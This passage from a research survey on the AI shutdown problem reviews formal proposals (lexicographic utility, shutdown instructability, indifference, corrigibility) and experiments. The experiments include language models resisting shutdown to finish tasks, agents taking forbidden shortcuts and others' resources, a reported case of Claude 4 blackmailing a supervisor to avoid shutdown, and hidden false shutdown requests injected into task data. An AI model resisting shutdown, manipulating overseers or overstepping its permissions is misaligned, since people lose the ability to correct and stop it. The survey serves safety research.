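The bonus has to exceed anything the robot could gain by disobeying. If the robot can gain up to 10 per task by disobeying, a bonus of 25 is enough for two tasks, but with three it could gain 30 and would block the shutdown. No finite bonus is enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus fails too, because adding infinity to the value of both good and bad work makes them equal, so the robot has no reason to prefer good work.

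The paper proposes a lexicographic utility, which works like alphabetical order. The robot first compares its options by whether they comply with the instruction, and uses the task only to break ties. It still prefers good work to bad, but no amount of good work can make up for disobedience. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean, meaning that some differences in value are too large for any number of smaller ones to add up to.

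Within the model, this meets D1 and stops the robot from blocking a shutdown it has been told to carry out or causing one it has been told not to. It covers less of D2 and D3 than this result suggests, because the model fixes the instruction before the robot acts and gives the robot no way to influence what the human wants. The model doesn't cover D4.

The robot in the model also knows for certain whether it is complying. Outside the model, almost anything it does might slightly change the chance that a future shutdown will work. If the top rank went to the *probability* of complying, the robot would give up any amount of work to raise that probability by a billionth. This is why Soares and colleagues rejected giving D4 absolute priority. The 2025 paper recognises a similar difficulty with a strict rule against killing, which might forbid a robot to drive a car because every trip carries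 some risk. It replies that "shut down when told" is a much clearer instruction, and that other safeguards can deal with the results, as a qualified pilot can when an autopilot switches off. A clearer instruction is easier to interpret, but it remains uncertain whether the robot will be able to follow it. Finite weights like Nayebi's limit how much work the robot will sacrifice, but they fail when the task is worth more than the designers allowed for.

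The paper presents lexicographic utility as one of three requirements. The other two are uncertainty about what people want, as in the off-switch game, and allowing for people's own incomplete preferences. Suppose somebody judges holidays by both cost and comfort and can't rank a cheap hostel against an expensive hotel. If a developer makes her choose repeatedly, she may pick the hostel one day and the hotel the next. A robot that assumes she can rank everything will treat this as error, and if it is also certain of her utility function, it will never defer to her. The remedy is to let her say that she can't compare them. This requirement concerns the human's incomplete preferences, not the agent's as in POST.

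Learning the ranking from examples would be risky. If the data don't record which instruction the human had given, the robot will learn that shutting down is good or bad in general, depending on which kind of example is more common. It will then try to cause or prevent shutdown. The paper therefore recommends building in the top rank and learning only the task. It leaves open how to do this in a real system.

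### Defining the behaviour before the algorithm

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) begins by asking how an agent and its overseer would have to behave for the overseer to be in control, regardless of what produces that behaviour. Its example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. The chatbot can influence whether a user asks it to stop, and when she does, it can ignore her or open a new chat window.

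They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** If the human requests a shutdown, the agent shuts down, and so does every subagent it has created.
- **Vigilance.** The agent ensures that the human requests a shutdown whenever, on the information she has, shutting down has the higher expected utility for her.
- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down would leave the human, on average, no worse off than a neutral level of utility, which they set at 0.

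Obedience is defined causally, so the agent must shut down if something *made* the human request it, even in a situation where she would never otherwise do so. Carey and Everitt call an agent weakly instructable if it meets the other two conditions but obeys only the requests she actually makes.

Together, the three conditions guarantee that having the agent doesn't leave the human worse off. When continuing would be worse for her than a shutdown, she asks the agent to shut down and it does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. So she does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and the caution condition ensures that always shutting down is worth at least 0.

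Each condition is necessary for this result. Suppose talking to the chatbot is worth 4 to half its users and −6 to the rest:

| Chatbot | Average for users |
|---|---|
| Ignores requests to stop | −1 |
| Obeys, and users ask whenever they should | 2 |
| Obeys, but has made stopping worth −8 to everybody | −1 |

In the last row, the chatbot has made itself indispensable. Users for whom talking is worth −6 don't ask it to stop, since stopping would be worse. These users are still vigilant and the chatbot is still obedient, so only the caution condition rules this out.

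Of the 2015 requirements, obedience covers D1. It also covers D4, because a shutdown counts only if the subagents stop too. Vigilance covers the most worrying part of D2, since the agent can't avoid a shutdown by deceiving people or hiding information from them. It still permits other manipulation if the agent does enough good to make up for it. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The definition doesn't include D3 or D5, so a human may request more shutdowns than she needs to, and an agent that always shuts down can qualify.

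An agent could also help people by working out when it ought to stop, whatever they say. Carey and Everitt call this shutdown alignment. It needs less supervision, but it would allow a chatbot that confuses its users and then does the opposite of what they ask, provided it stops whenever stopping is better for them. This chatbot would fail a user who came to care about being obeyed for its own sake. Carey and Everitt prove that an obedient agent and vigilant people are both necessary, and together sufficient, for the agent to remain at least as good as a shutdown when people change their minds in ways that don't make them less vigilant.

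### Why indifference falls short

The definition separates two faults of utility indifference. One is the familiar neglect of subagents. Carey and Everitt show that causal indifference, Jessica Taylor's 2016 version, corrects this. Like the rule that she and Chris Olah proposed, it evaluates a plan as if an outside intervention had set the request, once to "carry on" and once to "shut down":

$$E[R_N \mid \text{do(carry on)}] + E[R_S \mid \text{do(shut down)}].$$

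$R_N$ and $R_S$ are the normal and shutdown rewards, and "do" marks the intervention. No correction cancels the second term, so the agent loses reward if it makes itself unable to stop.

Both versions still have the other fault, which is that an agent that doesn't care whether people request a shutdown also doesn't care whether they know enough to request the right thing. In Carey and Everitt's test case, a human is equally likely to want a shutdown or not, and she asks for what she wants unless she is manipulated. The AI can manipulate her so that she sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown she wants. If manipulation also slightly raises the AI's ordinary reward, both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate her and then obey whatever she says. Her average utility is −1/4, so she would have been better off shutting the AI down at the start. Indifference meets the definition only if we also assume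 that an agent that doesn't care about the request will leave people vigilant.

Carey and Everitt therefore propose an algorithm that directly imposes obedience, vigilance and caution. The agent can maximise any reward, but only among plans that satisfy all three conditions. If such a plan exists, the result is shutdown instructable by definition.

Vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the human's true utility function. If designers could write that function down, they could have the agent maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt raise this problem and answer that designers might approximate both conditions without knowing that function. They could have AI advisers debate a plan's merits, train the agent to explain its plans, use interpretability tools to detect lying, and favour actions with small or reversible effects. But Carey and Everitt's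 theorem requires vigilance with probability one, and they expect some existing methods to fall short. The definition is therefore more useful as a standard for judging other designs than as a design itself.

Nayebi proves that a robot can meet the 2015 requirements in the one-round game and still do more harm than good, since an obedient robot with a careless overseer may carry out bad plans. To show that the five components benefit the human, Nayebi has to add caution and vigilance as assumptions. Carey and Everitt instead require the agent to ensure that its overseer is vigilant, which is much harder than assuming that she is.

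### Willingness to accept correction as a goal

All these designs treat shutdown as a special case that needs its own reward, rank or constraint. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in 2017 that accepting shutdown could instead follow from the general aim of an "act-based" agent, which considers what people want it to do in the short term. Most people want to be able to correct and switch off their AI systems, so an agent that served their present wishes would let them. If they were unhappy with how correctable it was, the agent would have misjudged those wishes and would have a reason to change.

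In *0. CAST* (2024), which opens a series of essays on "corrigibility as singular target", Max Harms argues that developers should train an AI to be corrigible, or correctable, and give it no other ultimate goal. An AI that also wanted to make the world good would have a reason to resist whenever it thought a correction would make the world worse. The AI Harms proposes would still do useful work, but only because the people in charge of it had asked. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), Potham and Harms restate the proposal for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. They argue that it is hard to specify human values with existing methods, and that these methods don't address an AI's tendency to seek power.

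If either approach worked, D1 to D4 would follow from the agent's general attitude, so nobody would have to write a separate $U_S$. D5 would change, because the agent would have no $U_N$ of its own to maximise.

Christiano and Harms both expect this attitude to reinforce itself. An agent that maximises paperclips resists changes to its goal, since a changed agent would make fewer paperclips. An agent that wants people to be able to correct it has no such reason to resist. If its makers find that it sometimes hides its mistakes, it will help them fix this, because hiding mistakes makes correction harder. The repaired agent will then help with the next fault. Christiano concluded that designers don't have to get the attitude exactly right, because an agent that starts close enough will move closer. He called this range of starting points a broad basin of attraction.

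They disagree about how to make an AI corrigible. Harms doubts that training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences will produce corrigibility by itself, and thinks developers have to aim for it directly.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* points out that the 2015 approach has no basin of attraction. With a working shutdown button, engineers can improve everything else about an agent by trial and error, but the agent doesn't help them improve the button. In Christiano's and Harms's versions of corrigibility, the agent is supposed to help with that too, so the argument depends much more on what the agent wants.

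The agent will help to correct only what it recognises as a fault. Suppose training has taught it to measure people's control by the number of settings on its control panel. It will add settings and repair broken ones. But if its makers try to replace this measure with a better one that would remove half the settings, the agent will see this as giving up control and have a reason to object. This resembles the AI that asks people about their favourite colour but never doubts that it should make paperclips. Harms himself warns that a near miss could still produce an agent that seeks power.

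A commenter on Christiano's argument describes how an agent might drift away from corrigibility. The agent realises that its supervisor could one day try to hurt one of the agent's friends, and resolves to help the supervisor in every case except that one. The exception seems harmless because the case will probably never arise, but the agent is no longer fully corrigible, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. The commenter admits that this is a made-up story about a humanlike machine, but says the same of the argument for a basin. Some of Harms's supporters accept that the basin metaphor overstates the advantage, but think a weaker and less reliable one remains.

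The drift story also shows why training is difficult. Developers can reward an AI for agreeing to shut down or give up power, but they can't directly measure *why* it agrees. An agent that values correction would earn the same reward as one that cooperates only while people are watching. Specifying the goal is no easier. Readers of Harms's essays have questioned whether honesty, obedience, caution and openness to repair are parts of one concept or just a list of things people want from an AI. This matters more for Harms than for Nayebi, who can measure each item separately. An agent with a single goal has no other goal to rely on if that one is badly defined.

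Neither side has had much evidence. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal, and that nobody had built a benchmark for it or trained a model to test it.

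## What do experiments on trained agents and language models show?

Hardly anybody has tested Harms's proposal, but researchers have often tested the narrower question of whether AI systems stop when people tell them to. In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave thirteen leading language models a list of maths problems. According to Thorstad's summary, a model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it learned that the next use of the command would start a script that shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

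At this stage the models had no instruction to allow the shutdown. Adding one reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When Schlatter and colleagues told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task, it still resisted in 67% of runs. The rate fell to 2% when they told it that this instruction took priority over all others.

The position of the instruction also mattered. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, notes that most models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt than in the user's message. One would expect the opposite, because developers use the system prompt for standing instructions that a user's request shouldn't override.

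Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but he thinks the experiment is little evidence about catastrophes. It used one task, nothing harmful was at stake, and once the models had an explicit instruction, most of the remaining resistance came from one model out of thirteen. These are good reasons not to infer a high risk of extinction from the results, but they are less reassuring about D1 and D2 (shut down when the button is pressed, and do not prevent the press), because a shutdown button isn't reliable if it works only when people find the right wording.

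### Survival, unfinished work or unclear orders?

The agent in the 2015 model prevents a button press because it can't gain any more $U_N$ after one, not because it wants to survive. A language model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems would behave in much the same way, with the user's task in place of $U_N$. An instruction to allow shutdown would then act like a higher reward $c$ for stopping, and Grok 4 would need a higher $c$ than GPT-5. The comparison isn't exact, because in the 2015 model the designers fix $c$, and moving a sentence from one part of the prompt to another wouldn't change it.

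There are two other possible explanations. Training might have given a model a lasting goal of staying on, whatever its current task. Or the model might have misunderstood which of two instructions its user cared about more. Some changes to the test could help to tell the explanations apart:

| Change to the test | If the model has a lasting goal of staying on | If it wants to finish the task | If the instructions are unclear |
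|---|---|---|---|
| Say plainly that shutdown comes before the task | It may still resist | It resists only if the drive is strong | It stops resisting |
| Cancel the task | It still resists | It stops resisting | It may still be confused |
| Say that the model will be erased and replaced | It resists more | Little changes | It resists less if this makes the order clearer |

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda made two of these changes to the maths test. They read the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before it acted and concluded that the model was mistakenly trying to complete what it saw as its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad reports that three leading models also stopped resisting when told how to let the shutdown happen, by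 continuing to request problems, or when told that they were about to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

The last result is the most informative, because a model with a goal of surviving should have resisted *more* when it was told that it would be erased. The result best fits the explanation that models resist when instructions are unclear, since the reason given for the shutdown also made it clear that people wanted it to happen. But it doesn't prove that the models have no lasting goal of staying on, because a model with a weak goal of this kind and a strong tendency to follow clear instructions would also comply. A model might also have recognised such an obvious test.

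In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) designed seven tasks to separate such causes. Each gives an agent office or computing work with an official procedure and a forbidden shortcut. Some shortcuts involve interfering with shutdown controls, and others involve taking another team's resources. Each task comes in eight versions, most of which change one thing at a time, such as how clear the rule is, how much is at stake, whether the agent has permission to use the shortcut, or whether the official procedure works. Ten models each did every version three times.

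The agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or about 5%, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases. Blocking the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, had by far the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points (33 more cases in 210 runs). Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. This suggests that agents break rules mainly when they can't finish the task otherwise. Only some of the shortcuts concern shutdown, so the overall rate doesn't measure shutdown resistance.

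If a model has a lasting preference about being switched off, it should be possible to measure how much the model would give up to satisfy it. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), a study of whether language models have coherent preferences, includes a prompt that could do this. The model chooses a number from 1 to 3 and receives that many points, but choosing 3 also brings a period of shutdown, whose length the researchers vary on a scale from 0 to 10. A model with a stable preference against shutdown should choose 3 when the shutdown is short and switch to 2 at a particular length. If each rewording of the question changes the length at which the model switches, it is probably reacting to the wording.

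### Stopping in the middle of real work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested newer models in a wider range of situations. They cut off a recording of an agent at work, added a shutdown request and observed what a model did next. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature that showed whether the request came from its authorised operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance.

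The recordings came from three sources: SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (sessions in which developers worked with coding agents). Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each source, with six kinds of request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

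In a separate set of runs, the models had no signature to check and no named operator. Biyani and colleagues also hid false shutdown requests in data that the models read during their tasks, where the right response was to ignore them. The results for Terminal-Bench show how much the models differ:

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a hidden false request |
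|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

In the 2015 model, the agent observes with certainty whether someone has pressed the button. A language model receives its orders as text, which other people can also write. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all genuine requests, but almost anyone could have stopped it. Qwen ignored every false request, but it also ignored nearly half of the genuine ones when it had no way to check them. D1 therefore requires a button that the agent can recognise, which the 2015 paper assumed.

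The signature check may not explain the whole difference between the two sets of runs. Models with the check also had instructions that named their operator and listed stopping as an option, and this alone may have made them more willing to stop. On SWE-chat, about 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort the reasons models gave for not complying, though these may not be the real causes. On Terminal-Bench, the model called the request suspicious in 39% of non-compliant responses. Most of these came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check that would have shown whether the request was genuine. On SWE-chat, the most common reason, at 26%, was that the task came first. In another 18.5% of non-compliant responses, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which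 looks more like a clerical error than resistance. On SWE-bench, the model gave no reason in about half of non-compliant responses.

Comparing kinds of request gives better evidence, because the researchers controlled which kind the agent received. One request said only that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the agent's changes. Although it didn't explicitly order the agent to stop, it produced the least non-compliance in all three sets of tests with the signature check. On SWE-chat the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a direct order to stop. A cancellation gives an agent less reason to resist than other requests do if its goal is to finish the task, but not if its goal is to stay on. In the runs without the check, however, an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer produced the least non-compliance.

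In the runs without the check, agents failed to comply most often when the order to stop came after a warning that they had used 95% of their token budget (tokens are the units of text that a model processes). Some models took the warning as a reason to hurry. Kimi K3, for example, wrote that it had to apply its fix before the budget ran out. This response combines a drive to finish with a misreading of the order, so the two explanations can both apply to the same case.

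When the interruption came had no consistent effect on compliance. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, where models more often wrote that they had nearly finished. But Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it called fewer late requests suspicious.

*ShutdownMod* tests D1 but not D2. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown. Thorstad describes a test that comes closer to D2. In it, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails from a supervisor who planned to shut it down, and tried to blackmail him into cancelling the plan. The test used a single scenario, so it shows that such behaviour can occur but not how often.

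### Training an agent to choose at random

Thornley's proposal and safe interruptibility are among the few proposals in the shutdown literature that researchers have tested by training agents. In 2017, Leike and colleagues tested safe interruptibility by training two kinds of agents in a small simulated world with interruptions. An agent that used a form of Q-learning allowed the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong had predicted, but an agent trained with a method that adjusts its policy directly learned to resist them.

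POST, which requires an agent to have no preference between lives of different lengths, is meant to work with methods of the second kind. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) tests a training reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agents move around a gridworld, a small board of squares, and collect coins. In the main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds four more. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long run.

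Training works as follows:

1. The agent plays the same gridworld many times. It can't remember earlier runs or tell one run from another.
2. In each run, it earns a preliminary reward for the coins it collects, as a fraction of the most it could have collected in a run of that length.
3. The trainers count how often the agent has already chosen that length in the series, and shrink the reward if the count is high.
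4. After the series ends, the count starts again from zero.

For a coin worth $c$ in run number $i$, the reward is

$$\lambda^{\,N - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $N$ is the number of earlier runs in which it chose this length. The constant $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and the experiment used 0.9. If the agent had used all lengths equally, it would have chosen this one $(i-1)/k$ times by now. The factor in front is below 1 if the agent has chosen the length more often than that, and above 1 if it has chosen it less often.

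In a series of two runs, an agent that always collects the best coin for its chosen length would earn:

| Way of choosing the length | First run | Second run, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 1 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| At random, with equal chances | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Long first, then short | 1 | 1.05 | 2.05 |

The agent would earn most by alternating, but it doesn't know which run it is in, so the best it can do is choose at random. It has no reason to choose at random between coins, because a worse coin always earns less in a run of the same length. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward over a series of at least two runs gets the highest possible score on both of the measures they use.

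The first measure is the usefulness score of a policy $\pi$:

$$\text{usefulness}(\pi) = \sum_l P_\pi(L=l)\,\frac{E_\pi(C \mid L=l)}{\max_{\pi'} E_{\pi'}(C \mid L=l)}.$$

$L$ is the length of the run and $C$ is the value of the coins collected. For each length, the fraction is the value the agent collects divided by the most any policy could collect in a run of that length, and the sum weights these fractions by how often the agent chooses each length. An agent that chooses each length half the time, and collects the 1-coin in every short run and the 3-coin in every long one, scores $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75$.

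The second measure is the neutrality score, which is the entropy of the agent's choice between lengths:

$$\text{neutrality}(\pi) = -\sum_l P_\pi(L=l)\,\log_2 P_\pi(L=l).$$

When an agent chooses between two run lengths, its neutrality score is 1 if it chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. An agent that chooses the long run nine times in ten scores 0.47. The score measures only how random the choice is, whereas in Thornley's theory an agent is neutral if it won't give up anything to change the probabilities of different lengths.

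Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins. The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button that extended the run, while the DReST agents pressed it about half the time:

| Training reward | Neutrality score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| DReST | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Both kinds of agent took about the same time to learn to collect coins, although the DReST agents also had to learn to vary the length of their trajectories.

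Dividing by $m$ could be a problem outside a gridworld, since nobody knows the most that an advanced agent could achieve in a given time. The researchers therefore left out the division in another gridworld, where one coin was always worth 1 and they varied the value of the other. The neutrality score stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, so a rough estimate of $m$ may be enough. But 0.5 is a lenient threshold, because an agent that chooses the same length 89% of the time reaches it.

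### From gridworlds to language models

A table of actions for one gridworld is little evidence of whether the training generalises, so in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others. They used two standard methods, PPO and A2C, which both adjust the policy directly. The DReST agents had neutrality scores of about 0.75 and 0.77 on the new gridworlds, compared with 0 for ordinary agents.

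The DReST agents also scored higher on usefulness, 0.74 with either method, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents did better on the training gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random stopped the DReST agents from fitting their training too closely, but they haven't tested this explanation.

The first version of Cullen and colleagues' paper, from April 2026, tested one small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. In October 2026 they announced that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of their earlier results. They reran the experiments on four larger models, varying the order and letting the models reason briefly before answering, and these results replace the earlier ones.

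In a typical training question, a model is given a dataset to analyse and chooses when it will be shut down and how good its work will be. It can score 5 or 3 with an early shutdown, and 9 or 7 with a late one. DReST rewards the model for choosing at random between the 5 and the 9 while avoiding the 3 and the 7. On new kinds of tasks, models trained with DReST had neutrality scores between 0.65 and 0.88. A perfectly random model would average about 0.90 under this method of measurement. Models trained with an ordinary reward scored at most 0.06 for neutrality. Every DReST model had a usefulness score of at least 0.99.

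The more important test is whether a model trained on these choices also refuses to pay for a longer life. In one example, a model summarises a legal case and can spend time on a script that makes an early shutdown less likely:

| Action | Chance of late shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't interfere | 35% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Interfere | 75% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

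Interfering lowers the score at both times but raises the average. An ordinary maximiser would do it, and an agent with Thornley's Neutrality would not. Cullen and colleagues asked 500 questions of this kind, and another 300 in which interfering raised the average by only a little. The models chose to interfere in these shares of their answers:

| Model | Main test: ordinary training | Main test: DReST | Small gain: ordinary training | Small gain: DReST |
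|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST reduced interference in all four models, even though the training questions never involved probabilities. This is some evidence for Thornley's prediction that training for POST moves an agent towards Neutrality. But the failure rate was still high for a shutdown button, since after training every model gave something up to influence its shutdown in about two thirds or more of its answers on the main test.

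Thornley and colleagues had expected agents with high neutrality scores to avoid such payments. They compare an agent that makes them to somebody who freely decides to toss a coin between two options and then pays to bias the coin. The language models often made these payments. Their choices between lengths may not have been random enough, or they may lack a further property that the theory needs, an unwillingness to pay to shift probability between things they don't rank. The results give no sign that a higher neutrality score brings less interference, which is some evidence against the first explanation. The model with the highest score, gpt-oss-20b (0.88), interfered more often than the one with the lowest, Granite (0.65), but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

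Cullen and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that DReST reduced interference simply by making the models' answers more random. Random answers would move the rates towards 50%, but Qwen and Granite fell below 50% when the gain was small. The trained models also still made sensible choices in other cases. They interfered in 95% to 100% of answers when doing so improved the score for at least one shutdown time and lowered it for neither, and in only 3% to 8% when it lowered both the average score and the score for each shutdown time.

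The results bear mainly on D2. As D3 requires, the DReST models almost never accepted a loss to bring shutdown forward, but neither did models with ordinary training. The tests don't cover D1, because no shutdown signal ever arrives, or D4, because the models build nothing. The usefulness score measures only a modified version of D5, in which the agent does well for however long it runs.

### What a neutral agent gives up

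This modified sense is the target of Thorstad's objection that neutral agents pay too high a price for safety. His example is a gridworld in which a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in a short run and two in a long one:

| Agent | Average coins | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Always presses the button | 2 | 1 |
| Presses it half the time | 1.5 | 1 |

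The usefulness score doesn't reflect the lost half coin, because both agents collect all the coins they can in the time they have. If the long run offered 100 coins, the second agent would average 50.5 and still have a perfect score. Thorstad concludes that the loss has no upper limit and that agents should often prefer a longer run, because it lets them do more good.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would be closer to the usual meaning of usefulness. They don't use that measure because an agent can maximise it only by preferring long runs, and agents with such preferences may resist shutdown. They also cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can still be useful in deployment, where they never choose between guaranteed run lengths.

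This reply answers the coin example but not the whole objection. In the legal summary, refusing to interfere lowers the average score from 5.5 to 5.1, and this loss would grow if a late shutdown allowed much better work. Asking for more time is also a way of influencing shutdown, and Cullen and colleagues suggest including such requests in training. A neutral agent might then not bother to ask for an extension that its user would gladly give, so the user would have to notice the need and offer one.

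The size of this loss in practice is unknown. Cullen and colleagues plan to train agents directly for Neutrality and measure how much the agents achieve overall, which would be a fairer test than the usefulness score or Thorstad's example.

### From small agents to capable ones

The gridworld experiments show that DReST produces the behaviour it was designed to produce, though only in agents far too simple to resist human control. They don't show that this behaviour is safe, because that depends on Thornley's inference from POST to Neutrality. Of all the experiments described here, only the questions about paying to influence shutdown test that inference.

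Those questions are also much simpler than real decisions. They give exact probabilities and scores, offer two options and have no consequences for the model. A deployed agent would have to notice for itself that an action affects its shutdown, and might find ways to influence shutdown that the questions don't cover. The models were also asked to consider what they "actually" want, not only the arithmetic. All the models received this wording, so it doesn't explain the difference that DReST made, but without it they might have interfered more or less often.

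The models that interfered weren't obviously incompetent, since interfering raised their average score. A defender of POST could still reply that the theory concerns competent agents, and that more capable models may be less willing to accept a loss for changes they have no preference about. That may be so, but more capable models might also be better at finding ways to raise their score by interfering.

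In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani and colleagues interrupted far more capable frontier models during realistic work. Four of the seven models complied with all 3,000 requests they each received in the SWE-chat tests. If those requests were independent, the true failure rate would probably be below about 0.1%, which could still mean a thousand ignored requests in a million. But the requests weren't independent, because they came from only 50 sessions and six wordings, so the true rate could be higher.

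Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average estimates were 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, about the same as for a sample of real use. The lower estimate makes the SWE-chat results more credible, though it isn't direct evidence of what the tested models recognised.

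Every task in *ShutdownMod* also came from the prompt, whereas the 2015 paper concerned agents whose own $U_N$ conflicts with what people want. Such an agent might comply when interrupted while fixing a bug but resist when its own goal is at stake. Biyani and colleagues propose repeating the tests on models deliberately trained to have bad goals, and putting the shutdown mechanism where an agent could tamper with it.

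DReST has not yet been compared with other kinds of safety training. Thornley claims that POST is easier to instil than alternative conditions, and Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well each carries over to new situations. If an ordinary instruction to allow shutdown, or a trained aversion to resisting it, carried over just as well, developers would have little reason to accept the losses that Thorstad describes.
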